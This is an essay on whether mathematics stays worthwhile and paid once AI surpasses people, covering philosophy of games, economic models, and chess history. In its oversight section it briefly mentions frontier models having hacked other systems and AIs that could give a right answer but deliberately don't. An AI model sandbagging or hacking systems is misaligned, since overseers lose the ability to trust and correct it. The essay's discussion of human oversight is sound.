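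In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn objected that understanding comes on many levels. They wrote that Thurston might get by with informal explanations, but that he was a mathematician of extraordinary power and should be careful about generalizing from himself to others. They wanted mathematics to be reliable, which they thought required rigorous proofs. Computers can now supply that reliability by checking proofs, even ones that nobody understands. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) observes that philosophers of mathematics have traditionally asked how people justify their claims to knowledge, although we ultimately look to mathematics for understanding.

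Thurston thought that people do mathematics partly for its own sake. He wrote that they also want appreciation and like helping others with their problems. In a later remark, quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he said that the real satisfaction of mathematics is in learning from others and sharing with them. People get this social good from doing mathematics together, and it doesn't depend on outperforming AI.

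### Tao's list

In July, Terence Tao asked the International Congress of Mathematicians to suppose that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable fraction of mathematical research, and to consider what they would then want from it. In the written version of the lecture, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, gives a partial list of the goals of mathematics:

- solving open problems, both pure and applied
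- developing new theories, structures and techniques
- understanding the world around us
- building and sustaining a community of mathematicians
- training the next generation, and letting them guide where the subject goes
- adding to a shared, cumulative network of knowledge
- creating works of lasting beauty

Progress towards one of these goals used to bring progress towards the others. Solving a hard problem often required inventing a technique. The technique attracted other researchers, who trained students in it and wrote textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore reward people for solving problems and expect the rest to follow. Tao thinks this approach is now vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. AI companies have a financial reason to pursue whatever they can most easily demonstrate, and solved problems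 are ideal for that. According to Understanding AI, he said in the lecture that pursuing one goal can now come "at the expense of others".

Tao starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible, then revises it. Some solutions will be wrong, so somebody has to verify them. Nobody may understand a verified proof, so somebody has to explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest the result and decide whether it is worth using, and eventually it should appear in textbooks in its most natural form. Tao considers this last stage the most valuable and the least suited to automation.

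In July Tao said that mathematics was very close to having a major result whose verified proof no human could explain. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits that description well. Tao would call a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. The Riemann hypothesis is certainly true, but by that standard mathematicians still have most of the work on its proof ahead of them.

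Tao assumes less about AI's abilities than Koberda and Kontorovich do. If AI also explains results and builds theories better than people, as in the wide form of their Solved Axiom, it could take over most of the stages he describes, including solving problems, developing theories and writing textbooks. But it couldn't sustain a community of human mathematicians by itself, or make a student understand something without effort from the student, so the goals on his list that are safest from superhuman AI are the ones about people.

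### The library

In his blog post *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, Daniel Litt imagines a library of proofs and guides to test how much would be left for someone who had every answer. Suppose a mathematician walks in and asks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A guide brings her the proof, but she doesn't know half the definitions. The guide explains one, she tries it on an example and gets it wrong, and the guide spots her mistake. Thurston observed that specialists can often explain a new theorem to each other in minutes, though the same proof takes an hour in a lecture and hours or days to read in a paper. They are this quick because they already share the background. A perfect guide could teach her that background faster than anyone else, but she would still have to learn it before the short explanation made sense to her. Litt says she would work until she understood the answer,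 and that the job would be "not even close" to done.

Then she thinks of another question, perhaps because something in the proof surprised her. The guides can suggest questions too, but the library has infinitely many theorems and she has only one lifetime, so she has to choose.

Her life is very different from a research career, because she never finds out anything that wasn't already on the shelves. She is a lifelong student with an ideal teacher. Thurston names four occasions for joy in mathematics: making a discovery, working out for yourself what others already knew, learning someone else's way of thinking, and seeing or explaining something familiar in a new way. The library rules out the first, and perhaps part of the last if the guides already know every explanation. Someone who does mathematics mainly to make discoveries would lose their main reason for doing it, even though they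 would still have plenty to do.

An excellent guide might also make things too easy. Tao warns that a proof can be too slick, because the places where a human author struggled show the reader where to slow down. When he was young, he filled the margins of a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers. This is a good criticism of how AI writes proofs today. It applies less to Litt's guides, since an excellent teacher knows when to let a student struggle.

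### Dancing

*Navigating the AI crisis*, by the mathematician Tarik Aougab, treats mathematics as a human practice by definition. Nobody decided one day that people should start dancing or making music, he writes, and mathematics developed alongside these activities because it brought people joy and connected them to each other and their surroundings. He therefore thinks machines could no more take over all of mathematics than all of dancing. He responds to the worry that AI might also become better at explaining mathematics by arguing that AI cannot be better than humans at the activity of humans talking to one another.

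This is true as a point about definitions, but it doesn't achieve much. If "mathematics" means something people do, then machines can't do it, but they can still produce all the theorems, and we would need another word for what worries Tsimerman.

The comparison is more interesting as a claim about value. A robot that dances beautifully gives me no reason to stop dancing, because I wanted to dance myself. But when machines took over washing clothes, most people were glad to stop doing it by hand, because they wanted clean clothes. Mathematics is like laundry when an engineer needs an equation solved, and like dancing when someone wants to understand the equation or enjoys working on it. The argument therefore needs an account of what people get from doing mathematics themselves, which MacIntyre and Thurston supply.

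Aougab thinks that hardly anyone may be able to pursue mathematics at a professional level in the future. He might accept this if it came with something like a universal basic income, so that people had time to think and to create their own mathematics.

### Inquiring into what is already known

Mathematical research, unlike dancing, has an aim beyond the activity itself, which is to find something out. The hardest objection to the view that mathematics is worth doing for its own sake is therefore that once the answer is known, there is nothing left to inquire into.

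This puzzle goes back at least to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates restates Meno's challenge as a dilemma: a person can't inquire into what he knows, because he already knows it, or into what he doesn't know, because he won't know what to look for. In *Inquiry and Belief* (2019), the philosopher Jane Friedman defends a claim related to the first half, that you shouldn't inquire into a question while you believe an answer to it.

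Socrates responds with some geometry. He draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks an enslaved boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy suggests four feet, which gives an area of 16, and then three feet, which gives nine. Socrates's questions eventually lead him to see that the square built on the diagonal of the first one has an area of eight. The boy was inquiring even though Socrates already knew the answer, because the boy himself didn't. Whether a question is open depends on who is asking it, so a question that a machine has answered can still be open for a person who doesn't know the answer.

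Mathematicians often do know the machine's answer, though. Everyone now knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so nobody can sensibly inquire into whether it is. But mathematicians can still inquire into why it is true, which is consistent with Friedman's principle because they don't know that yet.

In a harder case, a machine can explain the reason in full, but a mathematician refuses to listen because she wants to work it out herself. If she really wanted to know, she would presumably ask the machine.

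### The Grasshopper

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they accept rules against this because without the rules there would be no golf. In Suits's Utopia, machines provide everything people need, and the computers already contain all knowledge. He argues that playing games is then the only thing worth doing. One inhabitant, called Seeker, wants to make scientific discoveries. He could retrieve any answer from the computers but chooses to look for it himself, so on Suits's view he is playing a game.

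The book's ending is darker, and Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* calls its conclusion "quixotic". The Grasshopper has a vision in which the Utopians come to feel that their lives are hardly worth living if they are merely games. So they persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses made by computers, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. They turn against the computers and outlaw them, and eventually everyone forgets that any of it was a game.

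Mathematicians could also tell themselves something false to keep their work feeling necessary, by insisting that human proofs are more reliable than computer-checked ones. The defence based on understanding doesn't require a falsehood, because people don't understand a proof until they have put in some work.

Suits also seems too quick to treat what the computers store as knowledge that people already have. Seeker is playing a game only if he turns down an easier way to reach the same goal. Looking up the verdict is an easier way to find out whether a statement is true, but it isn't enough for him to understand the statement. For that he can study the computer's explanation, which is an ordinary way of learning and involves no unnecessary obstacle. He starts playing a game when he refuses the explanation as well.

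Melanie Erspamer and Michael Ridge find a contradiction in Suits's Utopia. He says that games require inefficient means, but he defines inefficiency so that it can't exist where nothing is scarce. His Utopia could therefore contain no games. This problem doesn't apply to mathematicians with superhuman AI, because they would still have limited time and could spend more of it than they need to.

Even if mathematics is a game, it need not be trivial. In *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas agree that games are valuable in themselves but disagree about why. Hurka argues that the rules make a goal hard to reach, and that doing something difficult is good in itself. Players also choose the game because it is difficult, and he thinks that choosing a good activity for what makes it good is a further good. On his view, the goal can be worthless because the value lies entirely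 in the process. Tasioulas answers that the main good of games is play. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both difficulty and play.

Hurka's view implies that mathematics has to stay hard to keep its value as a game, and that someone who asks for a hint at every step gets little from it. On Tasioulas's view, an amateur who spends an evening with easy puzzles may be missing nothing important.

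In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes achievement play, in which people play to win, from striving play, in which they play for the struggle. Striving players can't have the struggle without trying to win, so they take on the wish to win for the length of the game. An achievement player has every reason to read a strategy guide, while a striving player may avoid it so as not to spoil an evenly matched contest.

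A mathematician who leaves the machine's solution unread can be a striving player. She really wants the proof, but only while she is working on the problem, and for the sake of the work. This explains why she doesn't just ask the machine. Tsimerman, who says openly that he wants to win, sounds like an achievement player. But he had nothing left to win when he went back to the olympiad problem he had missed, so even he seems to have been striving at least once.

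### Three ways of going on

How much of the value survives depends on what a mathematician does once machines are better at mathematics. Suppose she proves a known theorem without help. She still has the difficulty, the exercise of her skills and the pleasure of finding the proof, and she comes to understand the theorem, often better than if she had read about it. But she discovers nothing new for anyone else unless her proof is new. If a machine would have explained the theorem just as well, she needs to be content with having played a game in Suits's sense.

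She might instead read a machine's proof until she understands it. She is then taking the most direct route to what she wants, so this isn't a game. She gives up the chance to find the proof herself but keeps the kind of value Thurston described. If nobody has understood the proof before, she also adds something to human understanding and can share it with others. Rubinstein's guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a step towards this.

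*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) is sceptical about digesting AI-generated mathematics. It treats solutions as less important to mathematicians than the act of solving problems, and writing as an irreplaceable step towards genuine understanding. It also notes that when Tao published a "digestion" of a new counterexample on his blog, he disclosed that he was reporting AI-generated thoughts. The objection is fair if the reader also leaves the digesting to the machine. She can avoid this by writing out the argument in her own words without looking at the file, which soon reveals what she hasn't understood.

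Her last option is to work on a question that no machine has been asked. Such questions often come from understanding an earlier answer. Once you know why the dominoes can't cover a board missing two squares of the same colour, you may wonder whether they can cover a board missing any one black and one white square. Ralph Gomory showed that they always can. His proof uses a closed loop that passes through every square once, moving between neighbours. The colours alternate along the loop, so removing a black and a white square leaves stretches with an even number of squares, which dominoes can cover.

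In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) expect that humans will always have untouched directions to explore, because provable statements multiply quickly and any AI has limited computing power. Joining every pair of k provable statements with "and" gives roughly k² new ones, and repeating this with the new statements gives k⁴, then k⁸. Ten statements become about 10¹²⁸ after seven rounds, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

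As they admit, this example is silly, and nobody would want to hear about most of those statements. If AI also becomes better at choosing questions, it may reach many of the interesting ones before people do. Still, a mathematician who answers a question nobody has asked makes a real discovery, and for a while only she knows the answer. Only this one of the three options keeps discovery, but it doesn't make her necessary, because the AI could have answered the question if she had asked.

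Mathematics can remain worth doing even if machines are better at all of it, though people whose main reason was to discover things or to be needed will find it worth less. That doesn't mean many people will do it, or that anyone will pay them. MacIntyre thought that no practice survives for long without institutions, and institutions such as universities depend on money and status, which are external goods. People also need company. Thurston, whose success in foliations had led other mathematicians to leave the field, wrote that most mathematicians have trouble staying excited about a subject, even when they are making progress, unless colleagues share their excitement.

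## Whether anyone would still pay for human mathematicians

Universities mostly pay mathematicians to teach and to do research. Superhuman AI would do the research better and might do the teaching better too, so somebody would need another reason to go on paying them. In their October dialogue, Koberda and Kontorovich argue that people would find one even under the widest form of the Solved Axiom. Kontorovich also agrees to suppose that governments, charities and companies stop funding human research altogether. He isn't asking what people ought to do. He wants to predict what they will do when they are free to choose, and for that he needs three further assumptions:

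- The Value Axiom: people who can think deeply for long stretches generally have richer lives, in the sense of flourishing, whether or not they earn more.
- The Training Axiom: studying pure mathematics is one of the best ways to develop this ability, "the more abstract the better".
- The Learning Axiom: most people who want to learn deep mathematics want to learn it from other people.

Kontorovich argues that because people want rich lives, some will want to learn to think deeply, and some of those will study mathematics, which is a good way to do that. They would rather learn from people, so they will pay human experts to teach them. The experts eventually retire, so somebody has to train new ones. Kontorovich calls the demand for experts the Expertise Demand Theorem and the demand for their successors the Training Demand Theorem.

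Universities survive almost by definition, since he uses the word for any place where experts gather to maintain deep knowledge and pass it on. If every existing university closed and a monastery in Vermont took over that work, he would call the monastery a university.

The experts would have to know a great deal of difficult mathematics and explain it aloud under questioning, because anyone could get a written proof from an AI. Kontorovich estimates that absorbing a deep piece of mathematics takes three to five years, and that listeners can tell within three to five minutes of a job talk if a candidate hasn't done so.

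### The axiom that pays the salaries

Without the Training Axiom, people who want to think deeply might study law or Sanskrit instead, and mathematicians would lose students to other teachers. Without the Value Axiom, some people would still study mathematics out of curiosity. But without the Learning Axiom, students would all learn from AI, which by assumption knows more and is more patient. Nobody would then pay a human expert, even if many people loved the subject.

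Kontorovich's evidence for the Learning Axiom is that children hated video lessons during the pandemic, even with real teachers on the screen, and that massive open online courses failed. Etingof and Gerovitch similarly point out that university students still go to class, though excellent texts and lectures have been online for years.

This is decent evidence that people want company while they learn. But it compares a teacher in the room with a teacher on a screen, and neither could tell exactly what each student had misunderstood. Their companions needn't be experts either. Ten students could learn topology from an AI and meet every week to argue about it, without employing anyone.

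People may prefer human mathematicians without being willing to pay for them. Many people prefer live music to recordings, for example, but most of the music they hear is recorded.

The derivation doesn't determine the number of jobs either. If each professor trains one successor over a 35-year career, the profession stays the same size, whether that is 50 people or 50,000. Kontorovich expects more demand for mathematicians than there is today, but his argument is only that demand won't fall to zero.

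### Better company than people

Koberda attacks the Learning Axiom by asking why an AI that is superhuman at everything couldn't also be superhuman company. He imagines a machine that has "hacked" the brain's social circuitry, so that even people who dislike AI feel the machine understands them better than most people they know.

Kontorovich grants that someone with enough drive to work alone with an AI will learn more than someone who learns with other people. He expects new Ramanujans to teach themselves advanced number theory in public libraries. But he thinks most people lack this drive and will be happier around others, because we are "basically furless apes". He thinks human nature is enough to preserve a culture of learning from people, which Koberda thinks may need protection.

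His answer doesn't fully meet the objection. A student needs a lot of drive to keep working with a dull machine, but Koberda's machine is delightful, and a student who craves company might never leave it. The axiom holds only if people specifically want *human* company, from someone who was once stuck on the same exercise. Many people do care about this and would be upset to learn that an old pen friend was a program, but it's much less clear how many would pay extra for a human teacher of algebraic geometry.

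Koberda also asks why anyone in a solved world would choose mathematics as the way to a richer life, when much of the struggle is unpleasant, some of it is a waste of time, and the AI has already worked out where every path leads. Kontorovich admits that he can't derive the Value Axiom from anything more basic. He accepts Koberda's suggestion to derive it from an Epistemic Axiom, which requires humans to keep a deep understanding of important subjects so that they can evaluate what machines do.

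That exchange weakens the prediction. Kontorovich had set out to argue only from what people will want, but the Epistemic Axiom is about what they *must* do. The axiom may well be right, but people often fail to pay for things they ought to have, so it can't show that anyone will pay for human mathematicians.

### A break in the chain

Koberda worries most about a break in training that nobody can repair. Universities might decide that they don't need mathematicians, funders might agree, and powerful people in technology might tell everyone that human thinking is obsolete. He mentions that the University of Chicago considered replacing much of its foreign language teaching with ChatGPT, though it seems not to have done so.

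Kontorovich replies that this would take many people making the same bad decision at once. He says some universities will hold out and do better, and others will copy them. He compares this to the argument over whether children still need to learn their times tables when calculators can multiply. Some schools dropped the tables, which he thinks hurt their pupils, but others kept them. He wants each university president to decide independently instead of following an order from above. When Koberda points out that a process lasting decades could break the tradition, Kontorovich concedes that this is possible but thinks it unlikely.

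Letting universities decide independently protects mathematics from a single bad order, but not from an incentive that affects them all at once. A president might close the mathematics department without being ordered to if applications have halved. If that was a mistake, it might become obvious only 20 years later, when the people who could have rebuilt the department had retired. In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Koberda (2026) calls it reckless to dismantle an apprenticeship system that took generations to build and assume that it can easily be replaced.

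One such shared incentive might come from other departments. Engineers and economists learn mathematics because their fields depend on it, and probably not for the richer life of the Value Axiom. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, thinks the real danger of replacement is that people in other disciplines who now look to mathematics for guidance will turn to AI instead. Mathematicians could then lose many of their students even if nobody had decided against mathematics.

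### Paying people to keep watch

Others argue that the public should pay for human mathematicians because it needs people who can check the machines. Koberda's concern is epistemic self-governance, people's ability to understand and judge for themselves the knowledge used to run their world. A society that receives correct answers but can't question them has given up part of this ability, even if nothing ever goes wrong. He compares this to flying, where an autopilot can do much of the work but airlines still employ highly trained pilots to supervise it and step in when necessary. He argues that if self-governance is worth having, people have to do the judging themselves, even where machines would do it as well or better.

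Etingof and Gerovitch describe mathematicians as an "intellectual reserve" and compare them to a fire department. Nobody can predict which expertise a future emergency will require, and experts take years to train, so society has to have them beforehand. They also have to keep doing research, because people stay at the frontier of a subject only by working there constantly. On this view, the public would pay mathematicians to do research that AI could do faster, much as it pays firefighters to train between fires.

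Po-Shen Loh, who teaches mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, applies the idea to every profession. *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (Loh, 2026) starts from his axiom that humans should help humanity flourish. He observes that no species has ever handed control to a less capable one, so he wants people to stay in control of AI. He doesn't mind that cars go faster than people can run, as long as people can still steer them. Older software followed instructions that people had written, but nobody can read the inner workings of a frontier model, and such models have already hacked other systems. He therefore wants an expert in charge wherever AI controls something important, from banking to drinking water.

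Loh expects this to create a "tsunami of skilled jobs", more than there are people to fill them. He thinks AI companies will then have to slow down to the pace of their overseers, or disasters at the unstaffed points will force them to. But a firm can also leave a point unstaffed, and if disasters are rare, it may save money for years. Firms will pay people to meet the need he describes only if laws, insurers or frightened customers require it. Loh acknowledges that his case depends on his axiom, and that without it humans are "optional".

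In Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak argues that as AI grows more powerful, people will have even more need of an educated society if they want to control their own destiny. He also argues for keeping people in research. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and that nobody was likely to for many years. Number theory is now used to protect secret messages, and GPS relies on relativity. Because curiosity-driven research can take decades to prove useful, Barak argues, nobody could soon verify that a community of artificial scholars was doing it as well as people do. Only this second argument supports paying people to do research, since the first mainly supports paying teachers.

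All of these proposals need someone to understand what the machines have found. Daniel Litt calls the human role the "locus of understanding".

### Judging work you can't do

An overseer of superhuman AI has to judge mathematics that she couldn't have produced. Sometimes that's easy. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 may take you a while, but checking a machine's answer of 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Lean extends this to proofs, since its kernel can check a proof that no person could have found.

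But in mathematics an overseer like this adds nothing to the machine's ability. If she caught errors that no AI could catch, a person working with AI would solve problems that AI couldn't solve alone, and the Solved Axiom would be false. So overseers have to look for something besides mistakes, such as an AI that could give a right answer and doesn't, or one that answers a question nobody meant to ask. Both are possible under the axiom, which concerns only what AI can do.

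Koberda points out that almost anyone can get an AI to produce a sophisticated argument, while finding a subtle flaw in it can take years of training. Lean can catch such flaws, but someone still has to work out what the result means and why the argument works. Koberda thinks that person needs enough mathematical skill to recognize a hopeless approach or an artificial generalization, but doesn't have to be a virtuoso who could carry out every hard argument unaided.

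That level of skill may not be enough if the proofs become unreadable. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem has 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean, and when Gamburd wrote about it in September, nobody had publicly claimed to have read it in full. He assumes that people could, but he is more worried that later proofs might have so many cases and connections that no one could follow them in a lifetime. By contrast, Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his and Alpöge's work on the same problem to Tao in half an hour by phone.

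Barak is more hopeful. People have always coped with complexity by inventing abstractions, which is how undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics with brains much like those of prehistoric people. He expects AI to compress its findings in the same way, even if people no longer follow every step. If he is right, an overseer could understand a great deal. But she would be relying on the machine she was overseeing to explain its own work, so she would need ways to test the explanation, such as working through an example herself or asking a rival system to look for flaws.

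The number of people needed for this may be small. Suppose a country wants 30 people in each of 60 fields of mathematics who can follow new work. That makes 1,800 people. By Loh's count, at least 7,000 had signed just one of this year's open letters on mathematics and AI, about four times as many. The true figure would be higher than 1,800, because experts need students, seminar audiences and colleagues to argue with, and some of the students will drop out. Countries could also share experts, which would lower it.

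Loh's control points would need far more people, but at most of those points a specialist in banking security or water treatment would be more useful than a topologist. The argument from oversight gives governments a good reason to keep a mathematical community alive, but much less reason to keep it at its present size.

### Comparative advantage

Economists' standard answer to the fear that machines will leave people with no paid work is that a worker can be worth employing even if the machine is better at everything. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo worked out for trade between countries.

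Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 proofs or 100 expositions (written explanations of proofs), while a mathematician can produce 1 proof or 5 expositions. The AI gives up one proof for every exposition it writes, but the mathematician gives up only a fifth of a proof.

Suppose that readers want 50 expositions and as many proofs as possible, and that the mathematician and the AI each have one hour. If she proves a theorem, the AI spends half an hour writing all 50 expositions and the other half producing 50 proofs, for a total of 51 proofs. If she writes 5 expositions instead, the AI writes only 45 and has time for 55 proofs. She should therefore specialise in exposition, which gives readers four more proofs.

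If an hour of AI time costs $10 and produces 100 expositions, each one costs 10 cents. She would still have a job, but it would pay at most 50 cents an hour, because she writes only five expositions in that time.

This result assumes that anyone can buy more AI-hours at $10 each. Suppose instead that only one AI-hour is available each day and that buyers value a proof at $50. The AI-hour is then worth $5,000. Her five expositions free a twentieth of it, so her hour is worth $250, which is 500 times what the same work was worth when AI-hours were unlimited at $10. Comparative advantage always gives her something to do, but she earns a living from it only while AI is scarce.

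The example also assumes that readers don't care who wrote an exposition. If they will pay more for one written by a person, as Kontorovich's students would for a human teacher, then her exposition is a different product, and the 10-cent version doesn't limit what she can charge for it.

Real prices already matter for some kinds of work. The top of Leech and colleagues' rough estimate for OpenAI's October results is $1,000. If a model can prove a theorem at that price, a mathematician who needs two months to prove it can't expect more than $500 a month from a buyer who only wants the proof.

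### Restrepo's economy

The economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what happens when this logic applies to a whole economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do every kind of economically useful work with computers, given enough computing power. He assumes that the economy develops AGI and that computing power then grows without limit. (He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

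Restrepo's model divides work into bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to increase for growth to continue. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work includes crafts, literature, hospitality and, he suggests, perhaps academic economics. Restrepo proves that computers end up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

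In the model, computers eventually work on every bottleneck task, although Ricardo's principle might suggest that people could specialise in some and leave the others to computers. The number of people is fixed while computing power keeps growing, so a bottleneck task that only people did would hold back everything else, and it would be worth using computers for that task too. Restrepo notes that Ricardo's theory never required both countries to specialise. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price, as the AI does in the example with the expositions.

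Wages then depend on how much computing a worker saves. In the simplest case,

wage = A × C,

where C is the amount of computing needed to reproduce the most demanding work that she can do, and A is the value of one unit of computing. People whose supplementary work stays with humans earn less than this, because otherwise it would be cheaper to automate what they do.

So wages stay above zero, but they stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all computers together might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher figure, ten billion people would contribute one part in 10²⁶ of that total.

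Total wages still end up at least as high as they were before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines that some workers move to a zone without AGI and produce as much as people used to. If they would be better off there, the economy wasn't using them efficiently, which contradicts his assumption of competitive markets. He also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce too, the people in the zone would have to bid against the machines' owners for it.

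The guarantee covers only the sum of all wages, so it doesn't protect mathematicians in particular. If mathematics is cheap to reproduce and plumbing is expensive, anyone who can do both will earn more as a plumber. In the model, wages for a skill can also fall suddenly when better algorithms automate the last task that kept it scarce. AI went from olympiad problems to a Millennium problem in little more than a year. If it learns the rest of a mathematician's job as quickly, mathematicians' wages could fall abruptly.

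Restrepo and Kontorovich disagree about the human touch. Restrepo treats it as something AI lacks but can make up for with enough computing. He asks whether you would still insist on a human therapist if an AI were as good as the best in the world, knew you perfectly and never got tired, and whether you would keep a sick child from a superhuman doctor. Hardly anyone would keep the child from that doctor. But someone learning topology for a richer life risks little by choosing a slightly worse teacher whom they like, so Kontorovich's axiom is more plausible for mathematics than a similar one would be for medicine.

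Restrepo closes by discussing the sense of being needed that people get from work. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI world "we would not be missed". Nearly all income would go to the owners of computing power, so he suggests sharing it through a universal income or by treating computing as a public resource. People could then afford to do mathematics without being paid for it.

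### Knowledge collapse

In Restrepo's model, workers earn what their work adds to output. But people who learn something often benefit others who never pay them, and three MIT researchers have modeled what can happen when AI gives everyone less reason to learn.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Their model rests on these assumptions:

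- Knowing the particular case is useless without the general knowledge.
- A person who makes an effort to learn about her own case also adds a little to everyone's general knowledge, but gains nothing from that herself.
- General knowledge goes out of date unless people keep renewing it.
- AI gives advice about particular cases, and adds nothing to general knowledge.

Good advice from AI makes each person better off today, so people put less effort into learning and general knowledge declines. Effort is worth less when there is less general knowledge to combine it with, so people cut back further. If the AI is accurate enough and people respond strongly enough, general knowledge eventually disappears and the advice becomes useless.

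The model measures general knowledge by its precision X, which is higher when people's estimates are more accurate. If everyone's learning adds an amount E in one period and the world changes by an amount D (a variance) before the next, then

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + E) + D.

Suppose D = 0.05 and X starts at 4. If learning adds 1, X rises to 5 and drifts back to 4, so knowledge holds steady. If AI halves the learning to 0.5, X falls to about 3.7 in the next period. If learning stayed at 0.5, knowledge would settle at about 2.9. But in the model learning falls further, because people with less general knowledge make less effort. Whether the decline stops depends on how much their effort falls.

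In the model, knowledge can vanish only if people react very strongly to a lower reward for effort. The cost of effort rises with a power α of the effort, and total collapse requires α to be below 1.25, which means that a 1% fall in the reward for a little extra effort has to reduce effort by more than 4%. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured this response. They add that professional norms, curiosity or institutional duties could keep people learning, and that the effort AI saves might go into harder problems, which would add to general knowledge. The best evidence of a decline they discuss is a drop of about a quarter in questions on the programming site Stack Overflow in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, but some of that reasoning may have moved to places researchers can't see.

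The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is plainly false in mathematics, where AI has proved general theorems in 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues cover this case in an extension where AI produces some general knowledge without human effort. Knowledge can still shrink to a low level, though not to zero, as long as the AI isn't a perfect substitute for people. If it were a perfect substitute, decisions would no longer get worse when people stopped learning. The remaining concern would be Koberda's, that the knowledge would exist but people couldn't judge it.

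The model also bears on Kontorovich's hope that not everyone will make the same mistake at once. The people in it are identical and face the same incentives, so they all cut back together, though each acts sensibly. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticizes the model for leaving out differences in what people want and any overlap between generations. Adding these could allow for enthusiasts who kept learning no matter what AI offered, and older people who taught the young. These would be the holdouts Kontorovich hopes for, though somebody might have to pay them.

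Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting the accuracy of AI's advice to keep people learning. The Stone Center's summary for general readers, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. In mathematics, this would mean making AI less accurate so that people still have a reason to learn the subject.

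Subsidizing mathematicians looks simpler. If their learning benefits people who don't pay for it, the public can pay them to learn, as it already does with doctoral students. The Stone Center also observes that AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it where training is mandatory, as in some professions. Either way, the number of mathematicians would depend on how much the public was willing to spend on human understanding, which could be much less than it has been willing to spend on theorems.

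## What happened to chess, Go and hand calculation once machines were better

Machines have overtaken chess players, Go players and people who calculated for a living. Their experience is better evidence than a forecast, though there are few such cases and none is quite like mathematics.

### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The machine's play in the second game astonished Kasparov so much that he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he kept up for nearly 20 years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. The best players could still compete with machines for a while, but in 2006 the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, a program running on an ordinary PC.

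People kept playing chess after machines surpassed them. Chess.com, the largest chess site, opened in 2007, when machines were already stronger than any human player, and it passed 200 million registered members in 2025. Many of those accounts are dormant, and the site has no figures from before Deep Blue. The boom also had causes besides engines, such as the pandemic and *The Queen's Gambit*, a Netflix drama about a chess prodigy that 62 million households watched in its first month. Windows on Theory is right that chess is "actually thriving", but that doesn't mean machines made it thrive. Engines have helped the audience in one way, by giving broadcasts a running estimate of who is winning, which lets a beginner follow a game between grandmasters.

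Prize money for the world chess championship has fallen. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990. Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million in 2024, about a third as much after inflation. Some leading players now earn a lot from online events and streaming, but most grandmasters can't live on prizes and have to teach or do other work.

The standard of play in chess has risen. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared 11.6 million decisions by elite players, most made between 1985 and 2021, with the choices of the best engines. The quality of the decisions improved steadily, with no sudden jump when machines took the lead. Only the youngest top players improved sharply in the late 1990s, when strong programs and the internet reached ordinary homes. Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster in 1958, at 15 years and 6 months, and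 his record stood until 1991. By 2021 the record was 12 years and 4 months.

People therefore still play chess, and a few still make a living from it. Whether humans still contribute anything to the best chess is a separate question, which we can answer fairly well from the history of human-machine teams.

### Teams and cheats

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which both players used a computer. He tried it in 1998 against Veselin Topalov. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, but with them the match ended 3–3, because Topalov's machine caught the tactical mistakes that Kasparov would have punished. In 2005 a chess site held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs' skill was knowing which program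 to consult about which position.

That was Siegel's type 1, where a person with AI does better than AI alone, but by 2017 an unaided program could win one of these mixed tournaments. Correspondence chess now looks very much like type 2. Its players have days to think about each move and may use engines, and at the top level nearly every game is a draw. The human may still add something, but it rarely decides a game. The useful partnership lasted somewhere between ten and twenty years. Mathematicians can't take much comfort from that, because AI has been improving at mathematics much faster than it did at chess.

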